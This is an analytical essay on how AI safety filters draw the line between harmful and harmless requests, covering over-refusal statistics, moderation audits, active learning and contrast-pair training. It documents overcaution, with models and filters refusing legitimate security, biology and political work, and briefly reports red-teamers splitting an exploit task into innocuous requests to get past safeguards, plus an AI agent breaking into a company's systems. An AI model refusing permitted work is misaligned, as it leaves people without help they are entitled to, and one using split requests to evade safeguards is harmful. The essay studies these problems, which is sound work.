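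The filter also affects tasks that have nothing to do with security. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so a difference between their scores can show the effect of the safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), by the blogger paddo, notes that in Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.1 lost 5.1 points to its cyber safeguards on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, even though the affected tasks had no cyber content. The share of tasks blocked could be higher, because the fallback model can still solve some of them. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before.

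Some misses have little to do with where the boundary is, because a filter can judge each request correctly on its own and still miss an attack split across several. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours trying to obtain working exploits. In ten sessions, its testers split an attack into requests that the policy allows, such as those for fixes and explanations, and never told the model the goal. Four of these sessions led to a working exploit, each with help from a less capable model.

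### Defenders who sound like attackers

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its security team wanted to use language models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the team first tried commercial models, but the providers blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

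Talos, Cisco's security research arm, cites the incident as an example of a "safety penalty", the time defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate work. It says the switch delayed Hugging Face's response, though Hugging Face does not say by how much. Talos advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to have a model they control themselves ready to use.

It isn't certain whose filter was responsible. Hugging Face didn't name the models, and Fortune (2026) mentions only an unnamed model from a leading US company. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. If that is correct, the blocks on Fable contradicted Anthropic's list, which puts log analysis and incident response in the benign tier, and came within weeks of the retraining that made the filter flag more harmless requests.

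A command looks the same in an attacker's session and in a defender's log, but the instruction around it differs. Hugging Face was asking what had happened, and a classifier that gave more weight to the instruction than to the quoted material could have recognised this. Other cases are harder to classify. A professional testing a client's network with permission may type exactly what a criminal would, and only the permission separates them. A classifier can't verify permission from the text, so more labelled examples won't solve the problem. Anthropic instead vets such users and gives them access with looser filters.

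Claiming permission may even make a refusal more likely. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 conversations based on requests from a student competition in which teams defend computer networks against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. When students mentioned that they were authorised or on the defending team, the models refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% otherwise.

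Campbell and colleagues then removed these claims from refused requests, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. That is better evidence than the raw comparison, but some of these requests would have been answered on a second try by chance, even with the claims left in. The paper's most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for requests with both an authorisation claim and an attack-related word, is less reliable because it comes from only about ten conversations, going by the paper's other percentages.

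The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest. This difference may be partly due to riskier work rather than the words themselves, because the students wrote the two groups of requests for different tasks, although Campbell and colleagues describe the groups as equivalent in meaning. System hardening, which means closing off ways into a computer, had the highest refusal rate at 43.8%, and the models refused no log analysis requests.

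The researchers also tried to predict which requests the models would refuse. A predictor that used only the attack-related words and authorisation claims ranked a refused request above an answered one 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A predictor that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a whole request's meaning and wording, did so 83% of the time. The models were therefore doing more than matching keywords. But embeddings carry far more information than two yes-or-no features, so the higher score doesn't show whether the models responded to meaning or to subtler features of wording.

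### Hate speech without the usual words

Websites can pay for services that score users' comments for hate speech. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five of these services in 2024 with about five million queries. The table gives the services' error rates on two human-written datasets. Civil Comments contains long comments with mostly explicit hate, and SBIC focuses on implied stereotypes.

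| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hateful missed | SBIC: harmless flagged | SBIC: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

All five services missed more hate when it was implicit. One text in the audit's data links a person's worth to the melanin in their skin, without using a slur or naming a group. The services also wrongly flagged arguments against hate, slurs that a group had reclaimed, and harmless text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. In one test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although only 200 were toxic. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often relied on identity words such as "black",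 much as OpenAI's 2022 filter reacted to "all immigrants". This reliance could also explain why they missed hate that names no group.

Some misses happen because the threshold is set too high. On ToxiGen, a set of largely machine-written texts with implicit hate, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. But it scored a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one about 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts. On HateXplain, a collection of short posts, Google's service ranked such pairs correctly only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, so no threshold would have worked well.

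Dialect errors can begin before training, in the labels. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Sap and colleagues that common features of African-American English were more strongly associated with hate speech than those of white-aligned English. Human moderators also have biases, and a model trained on their verdicts can reproduce them. The learned boundary may then match the labels perfectly and still depart from a policy that treats all dialects alike. The choice of sources can also cause errors. In one hate-speech dataset, one author had written 70% of the sexist tweets and another had written 90% of the racist ones, so a model could learn to recognise their styles rather than hate speech.

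### Near the line, by wording or by choice

If false refusals came only from a slightly misplaced boundary, they should become rare as requests move away from it. *RefusalBench*, a 2026 test of refusals on biology questions, lets us check this across developers. It has 47 prompts in each of three groups (benign, borderline and dual-use), and each model gets every prompt five times. It also includes separate, clearly dangerous prompts to check that models refuse when they should, and all six models below refused at least 95% of these. J compares the dangerous prompts with the benign ones.

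| Model | Benign refused | Borderline refused | Dual-use refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 54% | 82% | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 3% | 17% | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 91% | 100% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 52% | 88% | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 96% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 97% | 95% | 0.09 |

As expected, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused far fewer benign prompts than borderline ones. But GPT-5.5 refused at least as many benign prompts as borderline ones, so something besides distance from the safety boundary, perhaps vocabulary, must account for many of its errors. Kimi K2.6 refused nearly everything, much like Fable 5's filter at launch, but the refusal rates can't show whether its developer, Moonshot AI, intended this.

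Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have similar J values because J excludes the two middle groups. Their refusal rates on dual-use prompts differ by 65 percentage points. *RefusalBench* treats more refusals on these prompts as better, but a developer who wants to support professional biologists might disagree.

The blocks on debugging after the Amazon report are the errors most likely to be near the policy's line, because Anthropic had just trained the classifier to stop similar-looking requests. Errors on identity words, reclaimed slurs and attack logs depend on vocabulary and can occur far from the line. Rewording a request without changing its purpose is a good check for these. Anthropic intended most of Fable 5's biology blocks and could remove them only by changing its rules or narrowing its safety margin. If it had kept the launch rules, extra examples labelled under them would have taught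 the classifier to block the giraffe question more reliably.

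## Does it help to label the cases a model is least sure of?

A developer who can't label every case can still choose which ones to label. If cases fell on a scale with a single threshold, a learner could ask about the midpoint of the range where the threshold might be, and each answer would halve that range. Real requests have no such scale, so active learning for safety filters has to use substitutes for closeness to the boundary, most of which come from the model itself.

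### Choosing what to label

A developer trains a model on the existing labels, runs it on a large pool of unlabelled cases, and picks some of them by a fixed rule. People label those cases, and the developer retrains the model with the new labels added. In each later round, the developer scores the pool again with the retrained model and uses the same rule to pick different cases.

*LLM on a Budget* (2025) describes uncertainty sampling as the most common rule, because it is simple and efficient. In a safe-or-unsafe task, it picks the cases with scores nearest 0.5. If $p$ is the model's probability that a case is unsafe, its uncertainty is

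$$u = 1 - |2p - 1|,$$

which is 1 at $p = 0.5$ and 0 when the model is certain. Suppose a filter gives the question about limescale a score of 0.02, the one about vapour in a small bathroom 0.45, and the one about gassing a flatmate 0.98. Their uncertainties are 0.04, 0.90 and 0.04, so the bathroom question goes to a person. *DALL* (2026), a data-labelling system, uses the gap between the two most probable labels, which also works with more than two labels and gives the same ranking when there are only two. An operator who blocks at 0.43 should arguably look for scores near 0.43, where the decision changes.

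Another rule, query by committee, trains several models on the same labels and picks the cases they disagree on, much like the two networks of Cohn and colleagues. The committee can also be one model given different prompts. *General Hazard Detection* (2026) uses a plain prompt and one that adds reasoning cues and a request for a confidence figure. People then label the cases where the answers differ or the confidence is low.

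A developer can also look for similar examples with opposite predicted labels. If a model labels one ad as clickbait and a nearly identical one as harmless, its decision boundary runs between them, even if both scores are far from 0.5.

All these rules select cases near the learned boundary. These cases also tend to be hard for people, who then label them less reliably.

### OpenAI's three streams

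Harmful text is rare in ordinary traffic. In OpenAI's 2022 sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% hateful threats, so labeling 10,000 random prompts would turn up about four that involved self-harm and two that involved hateful threats. Markov and colleagues therefore filled each batch for labeling from three sources: random texts, texts with a high score for some category of harm, and texts with a score closest to 0.5.

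Markov and colleagues compared the three streams with purely random selection. Both versions started with 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, the current model scored 500,000 texts from OpenAI's traffic, and people labelled about 2,000 of them. About 40% of the texts selected by the three streams were undesired, compared with 3.4% of those selected at random. For hateful threats, the shares were 0.67% and 0.03%, or roughly 40 and 2 examples among 6,000 labels. After three rounds, the model trained on the three streams did better in every category on a separate set of real traffic. They reported a gain of up to tenfold for rare categories.

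This is good evidence that choosing cases beats random selection when harm is rare. It is weak evidence for choosing uncertain cases, because Markov and colleagues never tested the streams separately and left a comparison of selection strategies to future work. The high-scoring stream would have raised the share of harmful text by itself, and a model trained on only two hateful threats will probably improve when trained on 40, even if all 40 are blatant. The 40% also counts harmful cases, not borderline ones.

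### Google's few hundred expert labels

In August 2025, Google Research's *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* described a loop for finding ads that break a policy, such as clickbait. A language model first labels a large pool of ads using a short description of what to look for. Clustering then groups similar ads and finds where the two predicted labels overlap. Experts label the confusing ads in these overlaps, the model trains on their answers, and the loop repeats until the model's agreement with the experts stops improving.

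Google reduced the training data from 100,000 examples to under 500, while the model's agreement with experts rose by up to 65%. A summary by joejoe1313 (2025) reports about 250 to 450 expert labels over five or six rounds, and a 55–65% improvement for a model with 3.25 billion parameters. Google's production systems, which use larger models, needed up to 10,000 times less data with no loss of quality.

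The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the model and the experts agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. If 5% of ads are clickbait, a model that labels every ad harmless agrees with the experts 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0. The 65% is a relative increase in kappa, so it could describe a rise from 0.50 to 0.83 or one from 0.20 to 0.33, which would still leave the model a poor substitute for an expert.

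The comparison also changed the labellers, from crowd workers for the 100,000 labels to experts for the few hundred. Google measured agreement with experts, so expert labels would probably have helped even on randomly chosen ads. To separate the effect of expert labelling from the effect of selection, the same experts would have to label a few hundred random ads. If violations are rare, a random sample that small would contain very few, so the selection probably accounts for some of the improvement.

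### Starting from known cases

*Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes another Google system that finds cases without relying on a model's uncertainty. It looks for ads that become offensive only beside a particular search, such as a "Night Out Dress" shown to someone looking for a dress for an eight-year-old's graduation.

The team starts with ads that people have labelled offensive. In a graph, each ad is a point, and the links record how similar the ads' images and landing pages are. An algorithm spreads the "offensive" label along the links, and ads that pass a threshold join the original set. The team then uses this larger set to find borderline pairs of searches and ads.

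People labelled several thousand of these pairs to help train a large Gemini model. That model labelled millions more, and a small, fast model learned from its labels. In a live experiment, the small model let through over 80% fewer offensive pairs than the previous filter. The false-positive rate was the same, so the small model must be better at telling offensive pairs from harmless ones, not just stricter.

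The graph search was one of several changes. The previous filter was a shallow model trained on human labels alone, while the new one had a different design and far more training data. Another Gemini model evaluated the results. When its labels differed from those of individual experts on difficult cases, a panel sided with the model more often, but the evaluating model may still share some of the teacher's errors. "Borderline" here also means similar to something people had already found offensive, so the search would miss an unfamiliar kind of offence with no links to the original set.

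In *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, Pan, Tong and colleagues searched another way, using a model's internal states. They had an open model write harmful requests in seven languages and twelve categories, then rewrite them into requests that sound alarming but should be harmless, as in OR-Bench. From these they collected anchors, which are rewritten requests that several models tended to refuse, and a separate set of harmful anchors.

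For a request $x$, let $z(x)$ be the target model's internal state after projection into a few dimensions. The average of $z$ over the refused harmless anchors, minus its average over the harmful ones, gives a direction $v$. If $x$ is a rewritten version of the harmful request $s$, its score is

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{(z(x) - z(s)) \cdot v}{\|z(x) - z(s)\|\,\|v\|}.$$

A high score means the rewriting moved the request away from its harmful original in the direction of typical false refusals. Pan and colleagues used other models to filter out requests that still seemed harmful, then kept the 100 highest-scoring ones in each language and category. The resulting 8,400 prompts form a test called MORBench.

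The score measures direction, not distance, so a request can score highly and still be far from the boundary on the harmless side. The evidence that the method finds difficult cases is how often models refuse them, which the table shows for the English prompts.

| Model | Whole pool | MORBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.0% | 61.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.7% | 32.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.6% | 35.8% |
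| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 5.2% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| Baichuan2 13B | 0.3% | 1.6% |

The selection greatly increased refusals only for Llama 2, and mainly in English. The 7B model refused 16% of the Japanese prompts and 1% of the Italian ones. The method also looks for requests that resemble earlier refusals, so it may find a weakness that Llama 2 models share rather than a general set of borderline cases.

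Training on the selected prompts helped only slightly more than training on random ones from the same pool. On the hard prompts from OR-Bench, Llama 2's refusal rate was 76.5% before training, 75.1% after training on random prompts and 73.8% after training on selected ones. For Qwen2.5 the rates were 52.3%, 50.8% and 49.5%. Selection thus lowered the rate by a further 1.3 percentage points for each model. On MORBench the difference was 0.5 points for Llama 2 and 0.8 for Qwen2.5. These figures cover only harmless prompts, so even this small improvement could partly reflect the models becoming more permissive overall.

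Chen and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuning reduced Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals of such prompts far more, though its training data had the advantage of including some prompts from the same collection. How a developer trains on harmless lookalikes seems to matter much more than this method of picking them.

### When a model is confidently wrong

Uncertainty sampling can still work when the learned line starts in the wrong place. In the earlier example, the policy's line was at 0.70 and the learned line was at 0.575, midway between a safe example at 0.40 and an unsafe one at 0.75. The most uncertain case is at 0.575, far from the policy's line. A person labels it safe, and the learned line moves to about 0.66, so the next case to label is closer to the policy's line. That case is also safe, and labeling it moves the learned line to about 0.71, just past the policy's line.

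Labelling the cases a model is least sure of fails when the model is confidently wrong about a whole group of cases, as Cohn and colleagues' network was about its missing triangle. Suppose a filter has learned that polite requests are safe, and a burglar politely asks when a neighbour is away. The filter gives the request a harm score of 0.01. No rule based on uncertainty would select it for labelling, so retraining never corrects the mistake. Pseudo-labelling, in which a model's own confident predictions become training labels, could even reinforce it.

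*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured how well models' confidence identifies their mistakes, using about 1,400 items from seven safety datasets. If Gemma-2-9B passed its least confident cases to a person and decided the rest itself, its error rate on the cases it kept would be 8.2%, averaged over every possible cut-off, compared with 17.3% on all cases. For OLMo-2-7B, which missed 54% of harmful items, the figures were 24.6% and 32.2%. Both models made mistakes more often on cases they were less sure of, but many more mistakes remained among the cases OLMo kept.

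All six general-purpose models in the test were overconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides each model's log-odds by a constant, reduced this considerably. But it keeps the cases in the same order of confidence, so uncertainty sampling would still select the same ones.

A model's confidence can also fail to identify the cases that people disagree about. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested a cheap commercial moderation model on 142,658 comments, using the share of raters who had called each comment toxic to measure disagreement. How close the model's score was to 0.5 had almost no correlation with how much the raters disagreed (−0.04). For example, the model gave a score of 0.96 to a comment thanking someone for showing their "lack of a functioning brain", but only 59% of raters had called it toxic.

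To remedy this, Yadav asked the model six narrower questions about each comment, such as whether it was an insult or a threat, and averaged its uncertainty over the answers. This average ranked a comment from the most disputed quarter above another comment 75% of the time, compared with 46% for the model's uncertainty about toxicity itself. On a smaller set of 435 comments, the figures were 61% and 56%. The narrower questions worsened the ranking for Perspective, a specialised toxicity classifier whose own scores already tracked disagreement. The commercial model's original confidence also predicted which automatic decisions would be serious mistakes better than the narrower questions did. A developer therefore has to decide whether to look for disputed cases or likely mistakes, and check which signal finds them.

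A model's internal state can reveal mistakes that its score does not. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) trained two small predictors for each of three safety classifiers, one for its "safe" verdicts and one for its "unsafe" verdicts. Each predictor used the classifier's internal state to estimate the chance that GPT-5-Nano, applying a written policy, would disagree with a verdict. Reversing the verdicts that the predictors rated as probably wrong caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe cases that the classifiers had missed. Predictors given only the classifier's score caught a smaller share in every comparison, by 9 to 49 percentage points, because the classifiers had confidently labeled many of the missed cases "safe".

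The improvement also made Beaver, the classifier with the 81% result, block more harmless cases, 8.8% instead of 1.8%. Sandoval and Topcu used the estimates to change verdicts, but a developer could instead send the same cases to people for labelling, which wouldn't block anyone. Finding these cases requires access to the classifier's internal states and enough labelled mistakes to train the predictors. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a selection method that doesn't need the internal states. It learns to predict a language model's labelling errors from the model's labels and stated confidence. But if those misses have the same labels and stated confidence as correct answers, this method can't find them either.

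Labelling a random sample of confident cases doesn't rely on any such signal, but it is a slow way to find mistakes when they are rare. If one in a thousand confident "safe" verdicts is wrong, labelling 2,000 of them at random will turn up about two mistakes.

### Distorted samples and missing cases

Choosing difficult cases makes the labelled data unlike ordinary traffic, so an error rate measured on them says little about how often users meet mistakes. A developer can correct for this by recording each case's chance of selection. If the pool has $N$ cases, $L$ is the labelled set, $e_i$ is 1 when the model is wrong about case $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability of selecting that case, the estimated error rate for the pool is

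$$\hat e = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \in L} \frac{e_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Suppose a model is unsure about 2,000 of the 100,000 cases in a pool. People label a random 1,000 of these and a random 1,000 of the other 98,000, and they find 300 mistakes in the first group and 10 in the second. The error rate among the labeled cases is 15.5%. To estimate the rate for the whole pool, they count each mistake in the first group twice and each mistake in the second 98 times, which gives 1,580 mistakes, or about 1.6%. Most of these, an estimated 980, are among the cases the model is more confident about, though that figure is rough because it is based on only ten mistakes.

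If the developer had labelled only uncertain cases, the other cases would have had no chance of being labelled ($\pi_i = 0$), and no weighting could recover the error rate on them. This is a good reason to keep a random sample. OpenAI's random stream kept part of the training data close to real traffic, and Yadav tagged 24,965 randomly chosen comments separately from a larger sample that included extra disputed comments.

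A selection rule may also pick many copies of the same case. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (2024) notes that Google's ads include many duplicates and near-duplicates, and a hundred copies of one ambiguous ad would all have similar scores. The simplest fix is to remove copies first. OpenAI also limited the influence of large groups of texts by making sampling weights proportional to the square root of the number of samples. *Introducing GIST* (Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach, 2026) describes an algorithm that selects for both usefulness and diversity, with a mathematical guarantee on the quality of the result.

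A selection rule can only pick cases that are already in the pool. If the pool has only blatant attacks and everyday questions, the case the model is least sure of will only be the least clear of these, and labelling it leaves most of the gap between the two groups unfilled. Even Liu and colleagues, who deliberately kept disputed cases, ended up with few of them.

One remedy is to draw cases from a wider pool. Kumar and colleagues used ads that earlier filters had rejected as well as ads that users had seen, because the ads users saw would include few examples of what those filters already caught. When real cases are still too scarce, a developer can generate synthetic ones. For kinds of harm that remained rare after several rounds of active learning, OpenAI gave a language model existing examples, had it write similar texts, and sent those to people for labelling.

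Generated pools have gaps too. Pan and colleagues ended up with fewer prompts about privacy, politics, hate and illegal acts than about other topics, partly because their filtering removed more of them. Human labels also still matter. OpenAI's filter got worse when it added a large set of generated texts whose labels came from the instructions or examples used to produce them, without human checks.

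## Does training on pairs that straddle the line help?

A developer whose data contain no cases near the line can make some by altering existing cases until their verdicts change. Researchers use these pairs of original and altered cases, called contrast pairs, to test models, and can also train models on them.

### From near misses to edited reviews

An early version of the idea appears in *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (Winston, 1970), an MIT doctoral thesis about a program that learned from examples and "near misses", which fall outside a category because of one small difference. In *Lecture 15* of an MIT course, Winston illustrates the method with arches made of three blocks, two upright and one across the top. If the uprights touch, the blocks no longer form an arch, and since nothing else has changed, the program can infer that the gap is essential. A heap of blocks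 isn't an arch either, but it differs from one in so many ways that the program couldn't identify which differences mattered. According to *A Blocks World Learning Example*, a page of course notes, further arches widen the program's definition and near misses narrow it.

The photographer's question worked the same way in the earlier two-feature example, because it differed from the violent request only in intent. For any pair with an unsafe half $x_u$ and a safe half $x_s$, the maximum-margin conditions on the weights $w$ give

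$$w \cdot (x_u - x_s) \ge 2.$$

Only the features that changed can satisfy this condition.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to make such pairs by editing 2,500 film reviews to reverse their sentiment. Each edited review had to fit its new label, stay coherent and contain no unnecessary changes. One worker changed the "worst" scene in a sports film to the "wildest" and raised the film's rating from three stars to eight.

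Two workers edited each review. The researchers read all the results and rejected about 2%, leaving 2,440 pairs. They also had workers edit sentence pairs from SNLI, and three other workers then checked each label. The researchers dropped about 9% of the data because of that check and the need for complete sets. An edit took four or five minutes, and the whole collection cost $10,778.

When two workers edited the same review, the words they changed overlapped by only about a quarter. Evidently, edits can move a review across the line in many places, and each pair shows only one of them.

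### Political questions and political manipulation

López-Ávila and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on refusals, from their attempt to separate political manipulation from factual political questions. They first trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, only on about 40,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Its refusal rate on new prompts of this kind rose from 9.47% to 84.75%. It also became safer on topics outside politics, with the average share of unsafe replies across three general tests falling from 26.26% to 0.14%. But false refusals on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%, so much of that safety came from refusing prompts that sounded alarming.

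To mark the line more precisely, they used a generator to turn each harmful prompt into two new prompts on the same topic. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one asks the model to argue that the force's enforcement of the policy was malicious. The target was a clear violation in 40% of pairs, a borderline one in another 40% and a mixture in the rest. An automatic filter then removed malformed and off-topic pairs. It evidently didn't check facts, because one harmless prompt asks about the consequences of a 2019 military coup in Pakistan that never happened.

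These pairs are less closely matched than the edited film reviews. The two examples in each pair share a topic but differ in most of their wording, so a model might separate them by phrases such as "write a compelling argument". That phrase is a fairly good sign of a forbidden request under this policy, but a model that relies on it could miss a request for propaganda phrased as a neutral question.

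In a separate comparison, the researchers added the harmless halves of 4,986 pairs to a training set with 32,405 harmful prompts, then tested the model on 1,539 new pairs. False refusals on the harmless halves fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while correct refusals on the harmful halves fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. That is about 443 fewer false refusals and 64 more harmful prompts not refused. The paper doesn't give the model's consistency, the share of pairs it got entirely right, but the two rates imply that it was between 59% and 67% without the harmless halves and between 84% and 88% with them.

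A model that had only become more permissive would have lost many more correct refusals. Suppose its tendency to refuse follows a bell curve for each kind of prompt, and both curves have the same width. If $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, the distance between the two curves before the change was

$$\Phi^{-1}(0.9188) - \Phi^{-1}(0.3294) \approx 1.84$$

standard deviations. Moving the line alone until false refusals fell to 4.16% would have cut correct refusals to about 54%. The observed rate of 87.72% implies that the distance grew to about 2.89. The bell curves are an assumption, but the gap between 54% and 88% is large enough to suggest that the model got better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

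However, the improvement was local. The next table shows a similar comparison for two models after 12 passes through training data that always included 5,000 ordinary harmless prompts.

| Model | Harmless halves added | False refusals on pairs | Correct refusals on pairs | False refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | no | 53.0% | 90.6% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 4.6% | 87.8% | 13.2% |
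| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | no | 82.0% | 85.3% | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | yes | 28.7% | 81.0% | 19.2% |

Both models made far fewer mistakes on harmless political questions, but neither improved on XSTest, whose safe questions are mostly about other topics. López-Ávila and colleagues reduced errors on XSTest by training on a different set of 11,955 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as one about shooting in a competitive game. That set's 18 prompt types include all ten in XSTest, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity with the test's format.

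### Two losses for the two sides

The researchers trained the model differently on harmful and harmless prompts. For a harmful prompt $x$ with a refusal $y$, they used cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models:

$$L_{\text{refuse}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $y_t$ is the refusal's token at position $t$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to it, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. Lowering this loss makes the refusal more likely.

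For a harmless prompt, they compared the model with its original version, $p_0$, at each position in a stored answer:

$$L_{\text{keep}} = \sum_t \sum_v p_0(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{p_0(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The inner sum runs over every token $v$ that could come next. This loss, the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two versions make the same predictions and grows as their predictions diverge. Suppose the original model would begin its reply to a harmless question with an answer 98% of the time and a refusal 2% of the time. If training on harmful prompts raises the chance of refusal to 30%, the loss at that position rises from zero to about 0.28. If the chance of refusal were 74%, the loss would be 1.23.

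Training on the harmless half of each pair therefore penalises the model when refusals spread to questions it used to answer, but doesn't teach it new answers. As a result, the method tends to preserve the original model's false refusals. Qwen3-8B had few to preserve, since it refused only 2% of XSTest's safe questions before training. A model like Llama 2, which fully refused 38% of them, would probably need training on helpful answers instead.

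The source of the stored answers mattered too. When López-Ávila and colleagues used 5,000 ordinary harmless prompts with answers from another model, the trained model refused 15.2% of XSTest's safe questions. When they replaced those answers with Qwen3-8B's own, it refused 5.2%. With a different set of refusals, the same replacement lowered the rate from 25.2% to 4.4%. In both cases, the model gave slightly more unsafe replies on the general tests.

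A likely reason is that $L_{\text{keep}}$ compares the two versions only along the stored text. If another model wrote that text, many of the comparisons follow word sequences that Qwen3-8B would rarely produce, so they do little to protect the answers it would give. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because a guard model had also checked that Qwen3-8B's own answers weren't refusals. Adding the same check to the answers for the harmless halves made no significant difference, which suggests the source of the answers matters more than the check.

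Ordinary harmless prompts weren't a substitute for the pairs, though. After 12 passes, a model trained with its own answers to ordinary prompts refused 3.0% of XSTest's safe questions but 31.0% of the harmless halves of pairs. Another model was trained on harmless halves as well as ordinary prompts with external answers, and it refused 9.0% of the safe questions and 1.8% of the harmless halves. These figures are averages over two runs, and the second model saw about twice as many harmless examples, so the comparison is only approximate.

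All these results concern one topic, and most concern one model. The guard model that filtered the training replies also judged the refusals in the test, so any systematic error it makes would affect both. The same generator produced the training and test pairs, using an older set of prompts for the test pairs, and the researchers hadn't fully checked the two sets for near-duplicates. False-refusal rates on XSTest differed by up to eight percentage points between runs with different random seeds, so small differences between data mixtures mean little. The drop from 32.94% to 4.16% on pairs is much larger than that variation.

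### Templates, edited images and harmless prompts alone

OpenAI had tried something similar with its 2022 content filter, which classified even the phrase "black women" as hateful. To correct this, Markov and colleagues wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap either with a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or with an object such as "black blanket", which made it safe. Neither the word "black" nor the insult alone then predicted the label.

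The filter's score is the area under its precision–recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged texts that are hateful and recall is the share of hateful texts that are flagged. A perfect filter scores 1. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples to about 90,000 public ones raised the score for hate from 0.417 to 0.551. Adding another 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's traffic raised it to 0.843. The test texts came from the same traffic, which gave those labels an advantage, but the filter had to handle that traffic anyway.

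The synthetic examples raised the scores for seven of the filter's eight categories and lowered the score for graphic violence from 0.165 to 0.093. Even the self-harm score rose slightly, so pairing groups with objects can't explain all the changes. OpenAI didn't compare the synthetic set with 69,000 additional ordinary examples, so the experiment can't separate the effect of pairing from the effect of more data.

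*SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) automated the editing for images. The researchers started with unsafe images, each with a written policy and an explanation of what in the image broke it. GPT-4o turned the explanation into a short instruction, such as to remove a weapon, and an image-editing model carried it out. GPT-4o then checked each edit by answering about five yes-or-no questions on what should have changed and what should have stayed the same. This check rejected 72% of the edits, and the researchers rejected 23% of the rest by eye. They ended up with 1,510 pairs.

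They edited only unsafe images into safe ones, because an unsafe image usually has one thing wrong with it that can be removed, whereas there are many ways to make a safe image unsafe. The pairs were harder than ordinary images for all eight vision-language models in their main comparison. GPT-4o's accuracy was 63.1% on the pairs and 68.1% on a balanced set of ordinary images. The most common mistake on a pair was to call both images safe.

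Helbling and colleagues also trained small classifiers with between 2 and 32 images per class. Adding edited, safe versions of the unsafe images improved the classifiers' results on unedited images they hadn't seen. All the edited images in training were safe, so a classifier could have learned to treat traces of editing as a sign of safety. That shortcut wouldn't have helped with the unedited test images, which makes the improvement more convincing. However, the training sets were very small, and part of the benefit may come from having more images.

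A developer can also collect examples from only the harmless side of the line. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write roughly 16,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful, in 44 categories. One model wrote a prompt, a second judged whether it was really unsafe, and the first revised it in response. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one of several other models refused it and a final judge considered it harmless. People also checked the 1,100 prompts in the test set.

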